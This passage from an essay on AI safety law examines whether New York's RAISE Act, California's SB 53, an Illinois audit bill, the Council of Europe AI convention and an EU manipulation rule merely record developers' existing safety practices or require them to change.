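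The new state laws allow the same reasoning. New York's RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue for a violation, but its duties add to those in other law. A developer could follow its own published framework fully and still lose a negligence case. The framework could even help the plaintiff by showing which dangers the developer had foreseen.

### Recording a practice or changing it

The simplest way to tell whether a rule records existing practice or changes it is to ask what a company had to do differently when the rule took effect. One rule can do both, depending on the company. SB 53's main duty was to write a framework, and Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar documents, so for them it recorded existing practice. It required more of any large developer whose framework was missing or vague, and legislators had found that some reporting was inadequate.

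Some non-binding texts that later become law do not describe existing practice. Pasqua traces the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, to preparatory reports and consultations. These set out what governments and companies ought to do, so a treaty based on them may require nearly everyone who joins to make changes.

A rule that at first only records an existing practice can later constrain a company that wants to stop. Without SB 53, a large developer could delete its framework. The law requires it to keep one and follow it, although it can weaken the contents if it gives a reason. A bill received by the New York State Senate in May 2026 would close this gap by having the state set minimum standards for frameworks and review them every year. The bill was still in committee while New York's main law was waiting to take effect.

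The Illinois audits will change practice more directly. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, even Anthropic, which already uses outside reviewers, would need a yearly audit by a firm in which it has no financial interest and whose fee doesn't depend on the result. The auditor would see the unredacted documents, and the company would have to publish a redacted report within 30 days. The audit covers compliance with the law and the company's framework, not the safety of the model, so an auditor could find that a company had complied even if its framework was weak.

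The European rule on manipulation shows that it is easier to get a company to change its documents than its conduct. The rule led OpenAI to add manipulation to its legal framework, but OpenAI has not yet said what level of ability would stop it from releasing a model. If a later version sets that level and OpenAI withholds a model because of it, the rule will have changed what the company does.

From 1 January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the safety incidents that developers have reported, and its technology department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. If the first summary contains no incidents despite the Hugging Face breach, the most likely reason will be that legislators defined an incident too narrowly.
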